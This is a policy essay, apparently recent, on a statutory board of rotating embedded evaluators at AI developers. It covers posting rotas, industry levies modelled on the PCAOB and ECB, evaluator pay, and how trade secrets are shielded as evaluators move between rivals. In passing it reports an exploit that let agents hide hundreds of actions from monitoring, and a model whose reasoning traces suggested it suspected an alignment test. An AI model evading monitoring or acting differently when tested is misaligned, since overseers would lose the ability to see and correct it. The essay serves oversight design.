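| 24 months | 31.5 | 45 | 54 | 3 |
| 36 months | 33 | 42 | 48 | 2 |

Very short postings are clearly inefficient. Lengthening them from six months to 18 adds the equivalent of twelve full posts and, with six months away between postings, requires 24 fewer people. Doubling the length to 36 months adds only three more posts and reduces the number of people needed by only six, while giving evaluators twice as long to grow close to their hosts. If learning took a year instead of six months, an 18-month posting would lose a third of its value, and 24 months would look better.

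Eighteen months is a reasonable starting length for a posting, but this rests on a guess that evaluators become familiar with staff faster at an AI developer than inspectors do at a nuclear plant. That seems plausible because evaluators and engineers have similar training, often know each other already, and might work for the same employer next year. The board should record how the number and seriousness of findings change over each posting, and lengthen the term if evaluators are still improving when they leave.

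The statute should let the board extend a posting by perhaps three months so that an evaluator can finish an investigation, but never because the developer wants to keep them.

### A staggered rota

If all six evaluators at a developer left together, their successors would have nobody to ask except the developer's staff. The board can avoid this by replacing one evaluator every three months, which gives each an 18-month posting. Right after each change, the six would have served 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 months, so at least four would always have six months' experience or more at the developer.

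The first team's members need terms of different lengths because they all arrive on the same day. If the board gave them terms ranging from 12 to 27 months, every later posting could last 18 months. The table shows when each evaluator would leave, in months after the scheme starts.

| Post | First evaluator leaves | Second leaves | Third leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| 2 | 15 | 33 | 51 |
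| 3 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| 4 | 21 | 39 | 57 |
| 5 | 24 | 42 | 60 |
| 6 | 27 | 45 | 63 |

If all six developers followed this timetable, six evaluators would leave and six would replace them each quarter. The board could open with 36 evaluators. It would need six more at month 12 and another six at month 15, bringing the pool to its full 48. By month 18, the first evaluators to leave would have spent their six months away and could start again.

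With a pool of 48, the lottery has almost no effect on who is assigned. Suppose each team has six distinct roles, such as team leader, biologist and security specialist, and the board schedules rotations so that each role falls vacant at only one developer per quarter. The pool would have eight biologists, six of them in posts. Of the other two, one would have left a post only three months earlier and would not yet be eligible. The board would have only one name to draw, and the developer could work out a year ahead who was coming.

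Two extra people in each role would solve this. With ten biologists, four would be away when a post fell vacant, and three of them would have been away for at least six months. The board could draw one of those three. The pool would grow to 60, the same number that a compulsory twelve months away would require, but the board would have a choice of candidates. Evaluators would still spend a year away on average, though some would return after six months and others would wait much longer. Previous postings and conflicts of interest would sometimes reduce the three candidates to two or one, so it would help if some people could fill more than one role.

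The formula also leaves out resignations and handovers. If evaluators left at the rates residents left the NRC's programme in the mid-1990s, a pool of 60 would lose between seven and thirteen people a year. A one-month overlap between each evaluator and their successor would raise the minimum pool from 48 to 51. The overlap can be shorter than the NRC's three months because five colleagues stay behind, but there should still be some, since the person leaving may be the only one who knows why the team dropped a particular line of inquiry.

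Written records matter for the same reason. The GAO found that the OCC did not require its teams to document the internal deliberations behind important decisions about a bank, and made them delete drafts of key documents. The GAO objected that this made capture harder to detect. The practice would also leave a new examiner with conclusions and little idea of how anyone reached them. An AI board's evaluators should keep a working log that their successors can read, stored on the developer's premises if it contains secrets.

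Evaluators who are away from developers can design tests, train recruits or check published claims. Staff on loan can go back to their own organisation, provided it does not send them straight into another developer under a private contract, since that would end their time away from developers.

### How many rivals an evaluator sees

An evaluator who never returns to the same company will work inside three of the six developers over three postings, which take five and a half years with six months away between postings. The third developer therefore hosts someone who has worked inside two of its rivals, though the evaluator's knowledge of the first will be at least two and a half years old.

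Rotation also increases the number of people who know any one developer's secrets. Over five years of steady operation, a developer would host about 26 evaluators, including the six present at the start. Three-year postings would reduce the total to 16, and ten-year postings, like those at nuclear plants, would reduce it to nine. Confidentiality duties would still bind evaluators after they left, but 26 people have more opportunities than nine to break a rule or disclose something by accident.

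The board could limit the exposure by posting each evaluator to no more than three developers, then back to the first. With 18-month postings and six months away between them, an evaluator would return four and a half years after the first posting ended, slightly longer than the four years the NRC normally requires. By then, many of the managers and nearly all the code would have changed. Before approving a return, the board could ask what the NRC asks about its inspectors, including whether the company's senior management has changed and whether other qualified people are available.

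A cap of three would narrow the evaluators' view of the industry and further restrict the lottery. The board would also have to track which combinations of developers each person had seen. If two developers were racing to build nearly identical products, the board could bar anyone who had worked at one from going to the other. This is manageable for six developers and 60 evaluators, but each exception leaves fewer people eligible for the lottery. The board should therefore grant exceptions only for a specific overlap between two companies' secret work, and let them lapse after a year or two.

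## Funding the board and paying the evaluators

A board with a pool of 48 evaluators needs a large and steady income, and much of it will probably have to come from the industry. The source of the money matters less than whether whoever pays can punish an unwelcome finding. A restaurant's taxes help to pay for food inspectors, but the restaurant cannot stop an inspector's salary after a bad report. METR takes no money from developers, but they could punish it by withdrawing the free computing they provide.

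American banking provides a warning about relying on one large payer. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) reports that Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank regulated by the Office of Thrift Supervision, paid fees that covered 12 to 15 per cent of the regulator's budget. Examiners criticised the bank's lending every year from 2004, but the regulator took no enforcement action over these criticisms until 2008, the year the bank failed. In 2007 the regulator's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". Levin suggests that the fees only partly explain the delay, because the regulator also saw little reason to intervene while the bank was profitable.

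Banks could also change regulators by changing their charter type. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* describes the Office of Thrift Supervision as apparently trying to attract fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. A developer could not leave a statutory board so easily, but it might still try to withhold its fee.

### Where the money could come from

The simplest source of funding is an appropriation, money that the legislature votes to spend. Developers can't withhold it, but they can lobby the legislators who vote on it. Thomas considers congressional appropriations too unstable and would rather use the industry's money.

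Appropriations could still pay for part of the system. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in their Council on Foreign Relations essay that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing tools. A separate standards board would cost much less than a pool of evaluators, so a legislature could fund it more easily.

A compulsory levy on developers would raise more money and charge the companies whose models create the need for evaluation, but there are very few such companies. Thomas would instead charge companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Foreign developers and people running freely downloadable models on American machines would then contribute too. The statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing, to prevent underfunding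 and unchecked growth.

Thomas expects this charge to dilute each developer's influence over the money. The charge would spread the cost widely, but the board would still collect it from a fairly small number of computing providers, some of which, such as Google, also train their own models. The law would also have to cover developers that build their own data centres, since they could otherwise avoid the charge.

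Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that could start without legislation. Leading AI companies would pay into it, and an independent non-profit would run it and choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. Because joining would be voluntary, however, a company could presumably leave, perhaps after a bad report.

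They also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's recent fundraising casts some doubt on the claim that it is too small, since donors committed $71 million in six months, almost enough to pay for the example board for a year. But donors can lose interest, and some may have investments in developers. Their money would suit research on new tests better than permanent posts.

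The board could also charge a fee for each assessment. ACUS (2023), a study for the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, distinguishes fees for individual transactions, such as filing an application, from fees that companies pay periodically. A transaction fee could work for a test before a model's release, but it is less suitable for embedded evaluators, who may spend months following a training run that never leads to a release.

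### How the PCAOB and the ECB charge

The PCAOB's "accounting support fee" starts with its budget. The PCAOB subtracts the registration and annual fees it receives from audit firms and charges the rest to listed companies and stockbrokers. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee, and the PCAOB cannot collect more than its budgeted expenses. Listed companies divide their part by market value:

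company's fee = total charged to companies × company's market value / market value of all paying companies.

The PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* measures a company's market value as its monthly average over a year, and companies at or below $75 million pay nothing. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and only a tenth of their value is counted. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Funding* notes that many funds own shares in companies that already pay. Brokers divide a separate amount according to their capital.

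The fee totalled $306.0 million for 2026, with $280.3 million from companies and funds and $25.7 million from brokers (SEC, 2026). A company with 1 per cent of the relevant market value would have owed about $2.8 million.

The PCAOB has so many payers that it depends little on any one of them. In the PCAOB's early years, Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that the PCAOB would notify more than 8,500 companies, almost two-thirds of which would pay $1,000 or less. The largest 1,000 would pay 87 per cent of the total, an average of less than 0.1 per cent each.

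The European Central Bank (ECB) charges for supervision after the year has ended, when it knows the actual cost. The ECB's *Total annual fees* lists fees of €690.0 million for 2025, including €659.1 million from the most important banks. The ECB sets the total itself, so it does not need another agency's approval each year.

According to the ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?*, the important banks split 10 per cent of their total fee equally, except that those with assets of €10 billion or less pay half a share. They divide the rest according to their assets and risk exposure. In 2025, when 113 banks paid, a full equal share was about €583,000. A bank with 1 per cent of both the total assets and the total risk exposure would have paid roughly €6.5 million in all.

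If the ECB cannot collect a fee, it adds the missing amount to the next year's total, so the other banks make up the difference. An AI board could do the same, which would give developers a reason to object when a rival did not pay. But the board should collect its levy in advance because, unlike a central bank, it would need the money to pay salaries.

### A worked budget

Thomas estimates that an AI engineer costs $1 million a year. At that rate, 48 evaluators would cost $48 million. If other staff, security and computing cost half that amount, the board would need $72 million a year in total, less than a quarter of the PCAOB's 2026 fee. Expanding the pool to 60 would allow a better choice of evaluators in the lottery. It would raise the total to $90 million if other costs grew in proportion.

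Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05 per cent would raise $72 million if the six developers' capital spending totalled $144 billion. With a fixed rate, the board's income would rise and fall with the industry's spending, even if the number of evaluators stayed the same. The PCAOB avoids this problem by setting its budget first and then dividing it among the payers.

The table shows three ways to divide the $72 million among six imaginary developers. In the last column, no developer pays more than 25 per cent, and developers below that cap divide the remaining cost according to size.

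| Developer | Share of the industry | Equal fees | Fees by size | Fees by size, with a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $12.0 million | $28.8 million | $18.0 million |
| B | 20% | $12.0 million | $14.4 million | $18.0 million |
| C | 15% | $12.0 million | $10.8 million | $13.5 million |
| D | 10% | $12.0 million | $7.2 million | $9.0 million |
| E | 10% | $12.0 million | $7.2 million | $9.0 million |
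| F | 5% | $12.0 million | $3.6 million | $4.5 million |

Each evaluator costs the board $1.5 million, including the extra costs. If A withheld its fee and the board had no reserve, the board could pay for about 19 fewer evaluators with fees based on size, 12 fewer under the cap, or eight fewer with equal fees.

Equal fees give A the least leverage and make some sense, since every developer hosts six evaluators. But F would pay more than three times what it would under size-based fees, which could discourage new companies. The ECB's mixture of equal and size-based fees would hardly reduce A's leverage, since A would still pay $27.1 million if the equal part were 10 per cent. The cap is a reasonable compromise, although B would pay as much as A, which is twice its size.

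Whatever formula divides the board's funding among the six developers, at least one must pay a sixth (16.7 per cent) or more, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid of its regulator's funding. The PCAOB is protected partly by having thousands of payers. An AI board would have only a few, so it has to make it very hard for any of them to withhold money.

The statute also has to define size. Market value would be a poor measure because some developers may have no public share price, and Google's reflects many businesses besides AI. Spending on AI development, which the FRONTIER Act uses as one of its thresholds, would be better. The board should not follow the ECB in charging riskier companies more. A developer whose bill rose after an evaluator judged it dangerous would have another reason to fight the finding.

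### If a developer refuses to pay

A reserve equal to one year's spending, $72 million, would let the board keep all its evaluators while it pursued unpaid fees. If only A stopped paying, the reserve would last two and a half years with fees by size, four years under the cap and six years with equal fees. It would last two years if A and B both stopped under the cap, and one year if all six stopped. A developer could then hardly expect the board to run short of money and give in before a court ruled.

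The board could build the reserve by adding 20 per cent, or $14.4 million a year, to the levy for five years. Until the reserve was built, the board would need some financial backing from the government. Congress allowed the Treasury to advance money for the PCAOB's first year from the SEC's unspent funds, and a similar advance could cover an AI board's early costs. The statute would have to permit the reserve expressly, because a board that copied the PCAOB's rules would have to use any surplus to reduce the next year's fee. ACUS notes that some American agencies keep leftover fees to use in a shortfall.

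A reserve can cover unpaid fees only for a while, so the board also needs a way to make developers pay. The PCAOB charges 6 per cent annual interest on late fees. On A's $28.8 million, that would be about $1.7 million a year, which a large developer might be willing to pay. The PCAOB's stronger sanction is that an audit firm generally may not give a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's fee is overdue. An AI statute could similarly stop a developer from releasing a new model until it paid. The evaluators should stay even if the developer doesn't pay, since it might be withholding the fee to get rid of them.

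The PCAOB suspends these collection rules while a company challenges its bill. This does little harm because the PCAOB has thousands of payers, but an AI board funded by a few developers could lose a large part of its income to one long dispute. Developers should have to pay first and claim a refund later.

The board should not keep the fines it imposes, because it would then profit from finding breaches. Congress directed the PCAOB's penalties to scholarships for accounting students. An AI board's fines could similarly pay for training new evaluators.

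### Approval of the budget

If no developer can cut off the board's funding, whoever approves its budget can do it more financial harm than any developer can. For 2026, the SEC approved a PCAOB fee 18.4 per cent lower than the previous year's and a budget 9.4 per cent lower. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the PCAOB expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 during the year. An 18.4 per cent cut to the example board's levy would cost it $13.2 million, more than any one developer could withhold if all developers paid equal fees.

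Somebody needs to restrain a board that spends other people's money. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax". But budget cuts can weaken oversight even if nobody threatens an examiner. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* attributes the relative leniency of American state bank regulators partly to differences in staff and money and partly to their greater concern for the local economy. Banks treated more leniently were more likely to get into severe difficulty later.

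A levy may also be less separate from the government's budget than it appears. By law, the PCAOB's fees are not public money, but the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) records that the White House budget office applied automatic federal spending cuts to them. The PCAOB had to hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7 per cent, in 2026. It could use the money held back in 2025, so the cuts delay funding rather than permanently remove it. An AI statute could exempt the levy from these cuts.

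Thomas's minimum charge would limit how far a hostile agency could cut the budget. A minimum tied to the cost of a set number of evaluators would be safer than one tied to computing spending, which could fall in a bad year. The previous year's budget should also continue automatically if the agency misses its deadline. The SEC approved the PCAOB's 2026 budget on 22 January, three weeks into the year, after a lapse in federal funding delayed its earlier comments.

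### How much to pay evaluators

The board may not have to match developers' highest salaries. Many people at METR and Apollo could presumably earn more at a developer but have chosen not to. If evaluators accepted $500,000 on average and other costs stayed the same, the example budget would fall from $72 million to $48 million. The PCAOB spends $272.9 million on personnel, according to Thomson Reuters, or about $325,000 per employee. That average covers everyone from inspectors to office staff, so it does not show what an AI specialist would accept.

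A large pay gap with developers would still make recruitment harder and give evaluators a reason to hope for jobs at the companies they evaluate. But matching developers' salaries could cause trouble for organisations that lend staff, because an evaluator who earned $1 million during a posting and then returned to a much lower salary might find a developer's offer hard to resist. The board could avoid a sharp drop by paying more moderate salaries for as long as someone belongs to the pool, including between postings.

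Part of an evaluator's pay could depend on finishing a posting. If the board held back 10 per cent of a $1 million annual salary, the evaluator would receive $150,000 at the end of an 18-month posting. The payment should be automatic for anyone who completes the posting or leaves for a good reason, such as illness, so that neither the developer nor a manager can use it to influence a report.

People who leave the pool may also need compensation while they cannot work for a developer. If ten left in a year and the board paid each half of a $1 million salary during a one-year ban, that would add $5 million to the worked budget, which would be a fairly cheap way to make a strict ban acceptable.

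Developers can also pay their staff in shares that may become extremely valuable, which the board cannot match. It cannot give evaluators shares in the companies they check, for the same reasons that evaluators are barred from owning them. Koivula and Tlaie also warn against bonuses linked to an AI company's financial performance, because these create much the same financial interest as shares.

A proposal published by the Cato Institute would give bank examiners bonuses tied to the value of banks' debt and shares, and another bonus based on when they decided to take over a failing bank. It uses the prices of a suitable mixture of debt and shares as a measure of whether supervision is serving the public. This makes some sense for banks, because their lenders lose money when a bank fails. It would work badly for AI, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who had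 never invested in its developer. A report that delayed a release might prevent that harm and still lower the developer's share price. The board should therefore pay evaluators in cash, even though it will lose some candidates as a result.

### Whether to pay for accuracy

Auditors in the Gujarat trial drew their fees from a common fund and could earn a bonus for accuracy. An AI board could pay evaluators a similar bonus on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a model completed a specified hacking task or whether a developer ran all the tests it had promised.

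The bonus should not extend to judgements about whether a safeguard is adequate, because the board could usually compare such a judgement only with another evaluator's opinion. Suppose nine evaluators in ten would approve a safeguard, and the tenth notices a way around it. If agreement with a second evaluator brings a $50,000 bonus, the tenth will probably lose money by reporting the problem, so the bonus would discourage the report the board most needs.

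Paying evaluators for each confirmed weakness would encourage them to report many trivial faults. Someone who spent three months carefully establishing that a safeguard worked would earn nothing extra. Most evaluators should therefore receive a fixed salary. The board can refuse another posting to someone whose work is repeatedly careless, but it should not refuse one over an honest disagreement.

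## Protecting trade secrets when evaluators move between rivals

An evaluator with a fixed salary and no shares in any developer has little to gain from leaking a secret, but could still reveal one by accident. Suppose developer A spends three months on a training method that turns out not to work. An evaluator posted there learns this, and a year later sits in a meeting at developer B where an engineer proposes the same method. Even without mentioning A, the evaluator could save B three months by looking doubtful or asking about the method's weak point. The evaluator may not remember where the doubt came from, and A would probably never find out.

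The risk to trade secrets is the developers' best argument against a shared pool. Evaluators who leave a company still remember what they learned there. A developer that hires its own evaluators can choose people who will not work for its rivals, whereas a board would send the same evaluators to rival companies on a schedule.

On 13 October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators "could take proprietary information to rivals". They said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". One of them said the precautions under discussion were having developers' employees watch the evaluators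 at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the developers, said that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

The companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Neither company denied the fear about rivals in the statements Reuters reported, and Anthropic has since acted on it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company withholds the architecture of its models from METR's embedded team because such evaluators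 may also work for other companies.

Reuters did not report any case of an evaluator leaking a secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider leaks unlikely, but warn that people who review several companies could inadvertently carry "tacit knowledge" from one to another. Engineers already do this when they change jobs, and they have far more opportunities to use a rival's training method than evaluators do. But an engineer usually knows only one part of a company, while an evaluator may see many, and a developer could not refuse access to a board's evaluators. This risk justifies precautions, but it is a weak reason to abandon the pool.

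### What a rival could use

Secrets differ in how much they would help a rival and in how easily someone could carry them away in their head.

| Information | What a rival could gain | Could an evaluator remember it? | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A working copy of the model | No | To run the model and study its internals on the developer's servers |
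| Code | Time saved in building similar systems | The main ideas, but not the details | Code for monitoring, testing and rewarding models |
| Training methods | Months of experiments, including the failures | Yes | The parts that could teach a model to deceive or evade control |
| Data sources | Suppliers to approach and mixtures to copy | Yes | Whether the data contain dangerous topics or the answers to tests |
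| Release plans | A chance to launch first or cut prices | Yes, but they soon lose their value | Dates, so that tests finish in time |
| Safety failures | Ammunition for salespeople, and a warning about its own models | Yes | All of them |

Model weights are the most valuable of these secrets, but ordinary computer security can protect them because a thief would need a copy. Training methods are harder to protect because even a short remark, such as "They tried that on a large model and it failed," could be very valuable to a rival. Developers have the least excuse for keeping safety failures from evaluators, whose job is to find them.

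Evaluators sometimes need material that a rival would want. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes giving evaluators reasoning traces, records of a model's intermediate reasoning, when they need them to look for deception. A competitor could use such traces to train its own model. But when Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model's answers looked fine, and only the traces showed that it seemed to suspect an alignment test in 52 per cent of samples.

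### Narrowing what evaluators see

The simplest protection is not to show evaluators secrets they don't need. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for people who test models for dangerous capabilities:

- **Access Level 1.** Evaluators question the model and read its answers and reasoning. They can also test versions without the usual safety training, and they get basic information about the training data and safeguards.
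- **Access Level 2.** Evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. The developer explains its internal tests in detail.
- **Access Level 3.** Evaluators can examine and change the model's internal calculations. They also see a detailed breakdown of the training data and the full reports of internal tests.

The risk to the developer grows with each level. Someone with the word probabilities from Level 2 may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. Level 3 might let a skilled attacker reconstruct some of the weights. The developer can reduce both risks by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators use it only through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer Level 2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had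 tried the full internal access of Level 3 on a closed commercial model.

They also suggest that a developer that does not want to explain its training could give evaluators deeper access to the model instead. This would suit a pool well, because examining a model's internals probably teaches an evaluator less that a rival could use than reading the training plan would. But it has limits, since an evaluator trying to find out why a model learned to hide its mistakes may have to see what the training rewarded.

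These levels are for tests of models, so they do not determine how many messages, incident records or management decisions an embedded evaluator should see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) offers a more general rule from the developers' side. The developer should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect its training data and weights, and evaluators should show that they can keep secrets safe before they receive any. The rule is reasonable, but the developer can abuse it if it decides what is necessary, because an evaluator often finds out that a record matters only by reading it.

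METR's standard, which would give evaluators the same access as an employee studying similar questions, is a better starting point for embedded work. Someone studying a monitoring system would get its code and logs but not the method that makes the model cheap to run. The board could allow more or less access in exceptional cases. Anthropic already has a procedure for exceptions, since according to Clubic it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

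### Supervised rooms, company devices and split teams

OpenAI's summer pilot relied on escorts and on devices that stayed in the building. Charnock and colleagues list further safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, dedicated reading rooms, and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. These measures protect weights, code and datasets because they work well against copying, but they do almost nothing to protect a training method that an evaluator remembers.

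Supervision can also damage an evaluation. A developer can reasonably have an employee present in a room where evaluators read training code, but people will be less frank if that employee also sits in on their interviews. Even a list of opened files can cause trouble, because managers who learn that an evaluator has read everything about one incident can prepare their answers. The developer should therefore keep such records with a security officer who may not share them with the people under evaluation, and give the board a copy. Keeping records also takes less staff time than escorting evaluators, since full-time escorts for six evaluators would occupy six employees.

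Splitting access within the team is more useful for limiting what evaluators can remember and take to a rival. The example board would send about 26 evaluators to each developer over five years. If only the team leader and two specialists could see the developer's training methods, about 13 evaluators would learn them. The other half could test the model, read incident reports and interview staff without seeing a method that a rival might copy. The leader needs to see both kinds of material because some dangers can be recognized only by comparing them. For example, a strange pattern in an agent's logs may make sense only to someone who knows what the training rewarded.

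The board also has to protect secrets from the organisations that lend evaluators. METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The board should require the same separation of every lender, particularly one with a private contract at another developer. Evaluators then can't ask colleagues at their home organisation about a puzzling result. For each developer, the board could clear one or two outside specialists for the team to consult.

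### Moves to a direct rival

A pool could easily meet the ban on working at two developers at once, which Reuters described, because evaluators would already spend six months away between postings. The board could require a longer gap for the evaluators who know the most. If the three evaluators at each developer who see training methods spent twelve months away and the other three spent six, each group would fill 18 positions across six developers. With 18-month postings, the first group would need 18 × 30 / 18 = 30 people and the second 18 × 24 / 18 = 24. The total of 54 is six fewer than if everyone spent twelve months away.

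Nobody seems to have measured how long a training method stays valuable to a rival, so a twelve-month gap is a guess. Developers know more about this than anyone, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate. The board could ask them to name the secrets that justify a longer gap and to estimate when each will be out of date. It could later check those estimates against when the methods became public or the developer stopped using them.

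### What American law covers

Some American trade-secret law applies to everyone, including evaluators. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court. Information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An evaluator who sold one company's secret training plan to a rival could be prosecuted and sued, whoever employed them.

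The same law gives A much less protection against what evaluators remember. If an evaluator looked doubtful in a meeting at B because they remembered A's failed experiment, A would struggle to prove the connection. The Act also forbids courts to stop someone taking a job merely because of what that person knows, and restrictions on the job require evidence of threatened misuse. A court would probably also refuse to block a posting merely because of what the evaluator knows. The board's own statute therefore has to provide for any gap between postings.

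The Trade Secrets Act is stricter but applies mainly to public employees. It makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets they learn in their official duties, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face dismissal and a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The Act also covers a few others, such as people whom companies lend to federal agencies under a particular exchange scheme. It would bind a federal commission's own evaluators, but probably not someone whom METR lent to the commission under an ordinary contract, or anyone at a private self-regulatory organisation. Employees and borrowed staff in the same pool would therefore be under different rules. The board's statute should impose one duty of secrecy on all of them and make it continue after they leave.

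The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives government and company whistleblowers immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity has two large gaps for AI safety. A dangerous flaw may not violate any law, and staff at a nonprofit such as METR are not government officials. A developer's employee who shared a trade secret with METR could not rely on the immunity just because the secret concerned safety.

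Fear of secrecy rules already discourages conversation. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A statute could extend the immunity from lawsuits to anything an employee tells the board's evaluators about safety, whether or not it suggests a crime. It would need to ban retaliation separately, because the immunity would not stop an employer from dismissing someone.

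Federal law makes the documents that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) prepares or receives for an inspection confidential, and litigants cannot demand them in civil cases. The PCAOB may share them with the SEC and certain other authorities. The protection covers the records themselves, so it applies even though the PCAOB's staff are not federal employees. An AI board would need the same rule, or one developer could sue a rival and demand the evaluators' notes.

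Even so, confidential PCAOB information has leaked. In January 2018 the SEC charged six accountants over leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect at KPMG. The six included former PCAOB staff, two of whom had moved to KPMG. Those leaks gave a firm advance knowledge of its own inspections, so they are weak evidence about whether secrets would pass between competitors. Audit firms' methods are probably also more alike than AI developers' training methods, so a PCAOB inspector would have fewer secrets to pass on. The case is better evidence for restricting what evaluators may do after they leave.

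A rival could also seek trade secrets through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and another covers reports on bank examinations. These exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, though the Trade Secrets Act often forbids their release. The Freedom of Information Act would cover copies of a private board's reports held by a supervising agency, though not the board itself. The PCAOB's law expressly exempts inspection records held by federal agencies, and an AI statute could copy that clause.

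### A flaw that two developers share

A harder problem arises when an evaluator knows something that a second developer urgently needs. CNA reports that METR and Redwood, in their summer pilot at OpenAI, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Suppose an evaluator finds a similar exploit at developer A, which fixes it with a clever method of its own. A year later, the evaluator is at developer B and discovers that B's agents could escape monitoring in the same way.

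Suppose an evaluator who saw a flaw in company A's monitoring later finds the same flaw at its rival, company B. The evaluator can tell B immediately, because the flaw is in B's own system, but the report should use only B's logs and a demonstration on B's models. The evaluator should be free to look for the flaw despite having first seen it at A, since experience of how monitoring fails is a large part of what makes a rotating evaluator useful. The secret is A's particular design, including its repair. If B proposes its own repair, the evaluator should test it and report the result without hinting at why it might fail, because a series of hints could lead B to A's method.

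| Who | What they may learn | What they may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| B's engineers | The flaw in B's system, how to reproduce it and how serious it is | That A had it, or how A repaired it |
| The evaluator's team at B | The same evidence | The evaluator's knowledge of A's design |
| A few cleared staff at the board's headquarters | Both developers' names and the evidence from both | Nothing is off limits if it bears on the flaw |
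| A | That the board wants to test A's repair again | That B has the flaw |
| The other four developers | A test for the flaw and a deadline for running it | Both names |
| The official with emergency powers | Both names, if people are in danger | Training methods that do not bear on the danger |

Ideally, the board would have warned B long before the evaluator arrived there. When the first report came in from A, a staff member at headquarters could have turned it into a general test, such as making agents perform 500 known actions and counting how many appear in the monitoring log. Someone who had not read the report could then have checked whether the wording identified A. A could have had two days to object to the wording, but no power to stop the warning. The board would then have sent the test to all six developers, including A, on the same day, and each team of evaluators would have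 run it within, say, ten working days.

With only six developers, it is hard to keep the source of a warning anonymous. If the warning admitted that another developer had the flaw, B would have five suspects, each with a 20 per cent chance of being the source if B knew nothing else. The board could make the source harder to identify by regularly sending out tests based on published research or its own ideas. If half of all tests came from those sources and B could not tell which, the chance that any particular rival was the source would fall to 10 per cent. But B would guess the source at once if the warning came from an evaluator it knew had worked at A, so headquarters should send the warning. If only A and B used the technique in question, no wording could hide the source. The board would still have to warn B if the flaw could cause serious harm.

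The board could not tell each chief executive how the other companies had performed, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does, because each developer could then use its rivals' results in sales pitches against them.

B might still want A's repair, and the board could ask A to share it. A might agree, since a disaster at B could bring stricter rules for everyone. But the board should be very reluctant to force A to share it, because developers that expect to lose their best safety methods to competitors have less reason to invent them.

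### Who should decide what is secret

Developers can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings, even without being dishonest, because almost anything about a leading model has some commercial value. Evaluators may also withhold information without being told to. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings in the Hugging Face report, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions on editing and redacting it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

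METR's report of 5 November on the pace of research at Anthropic shows how difficult it can be to decide what to keep confidential. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's disclosure that the removed material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, and adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among them.

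Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic did let METR publish its alarming conclusion. But outsiders cannot verify the argument, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to redact the details even if the safety case for doing so was weak.

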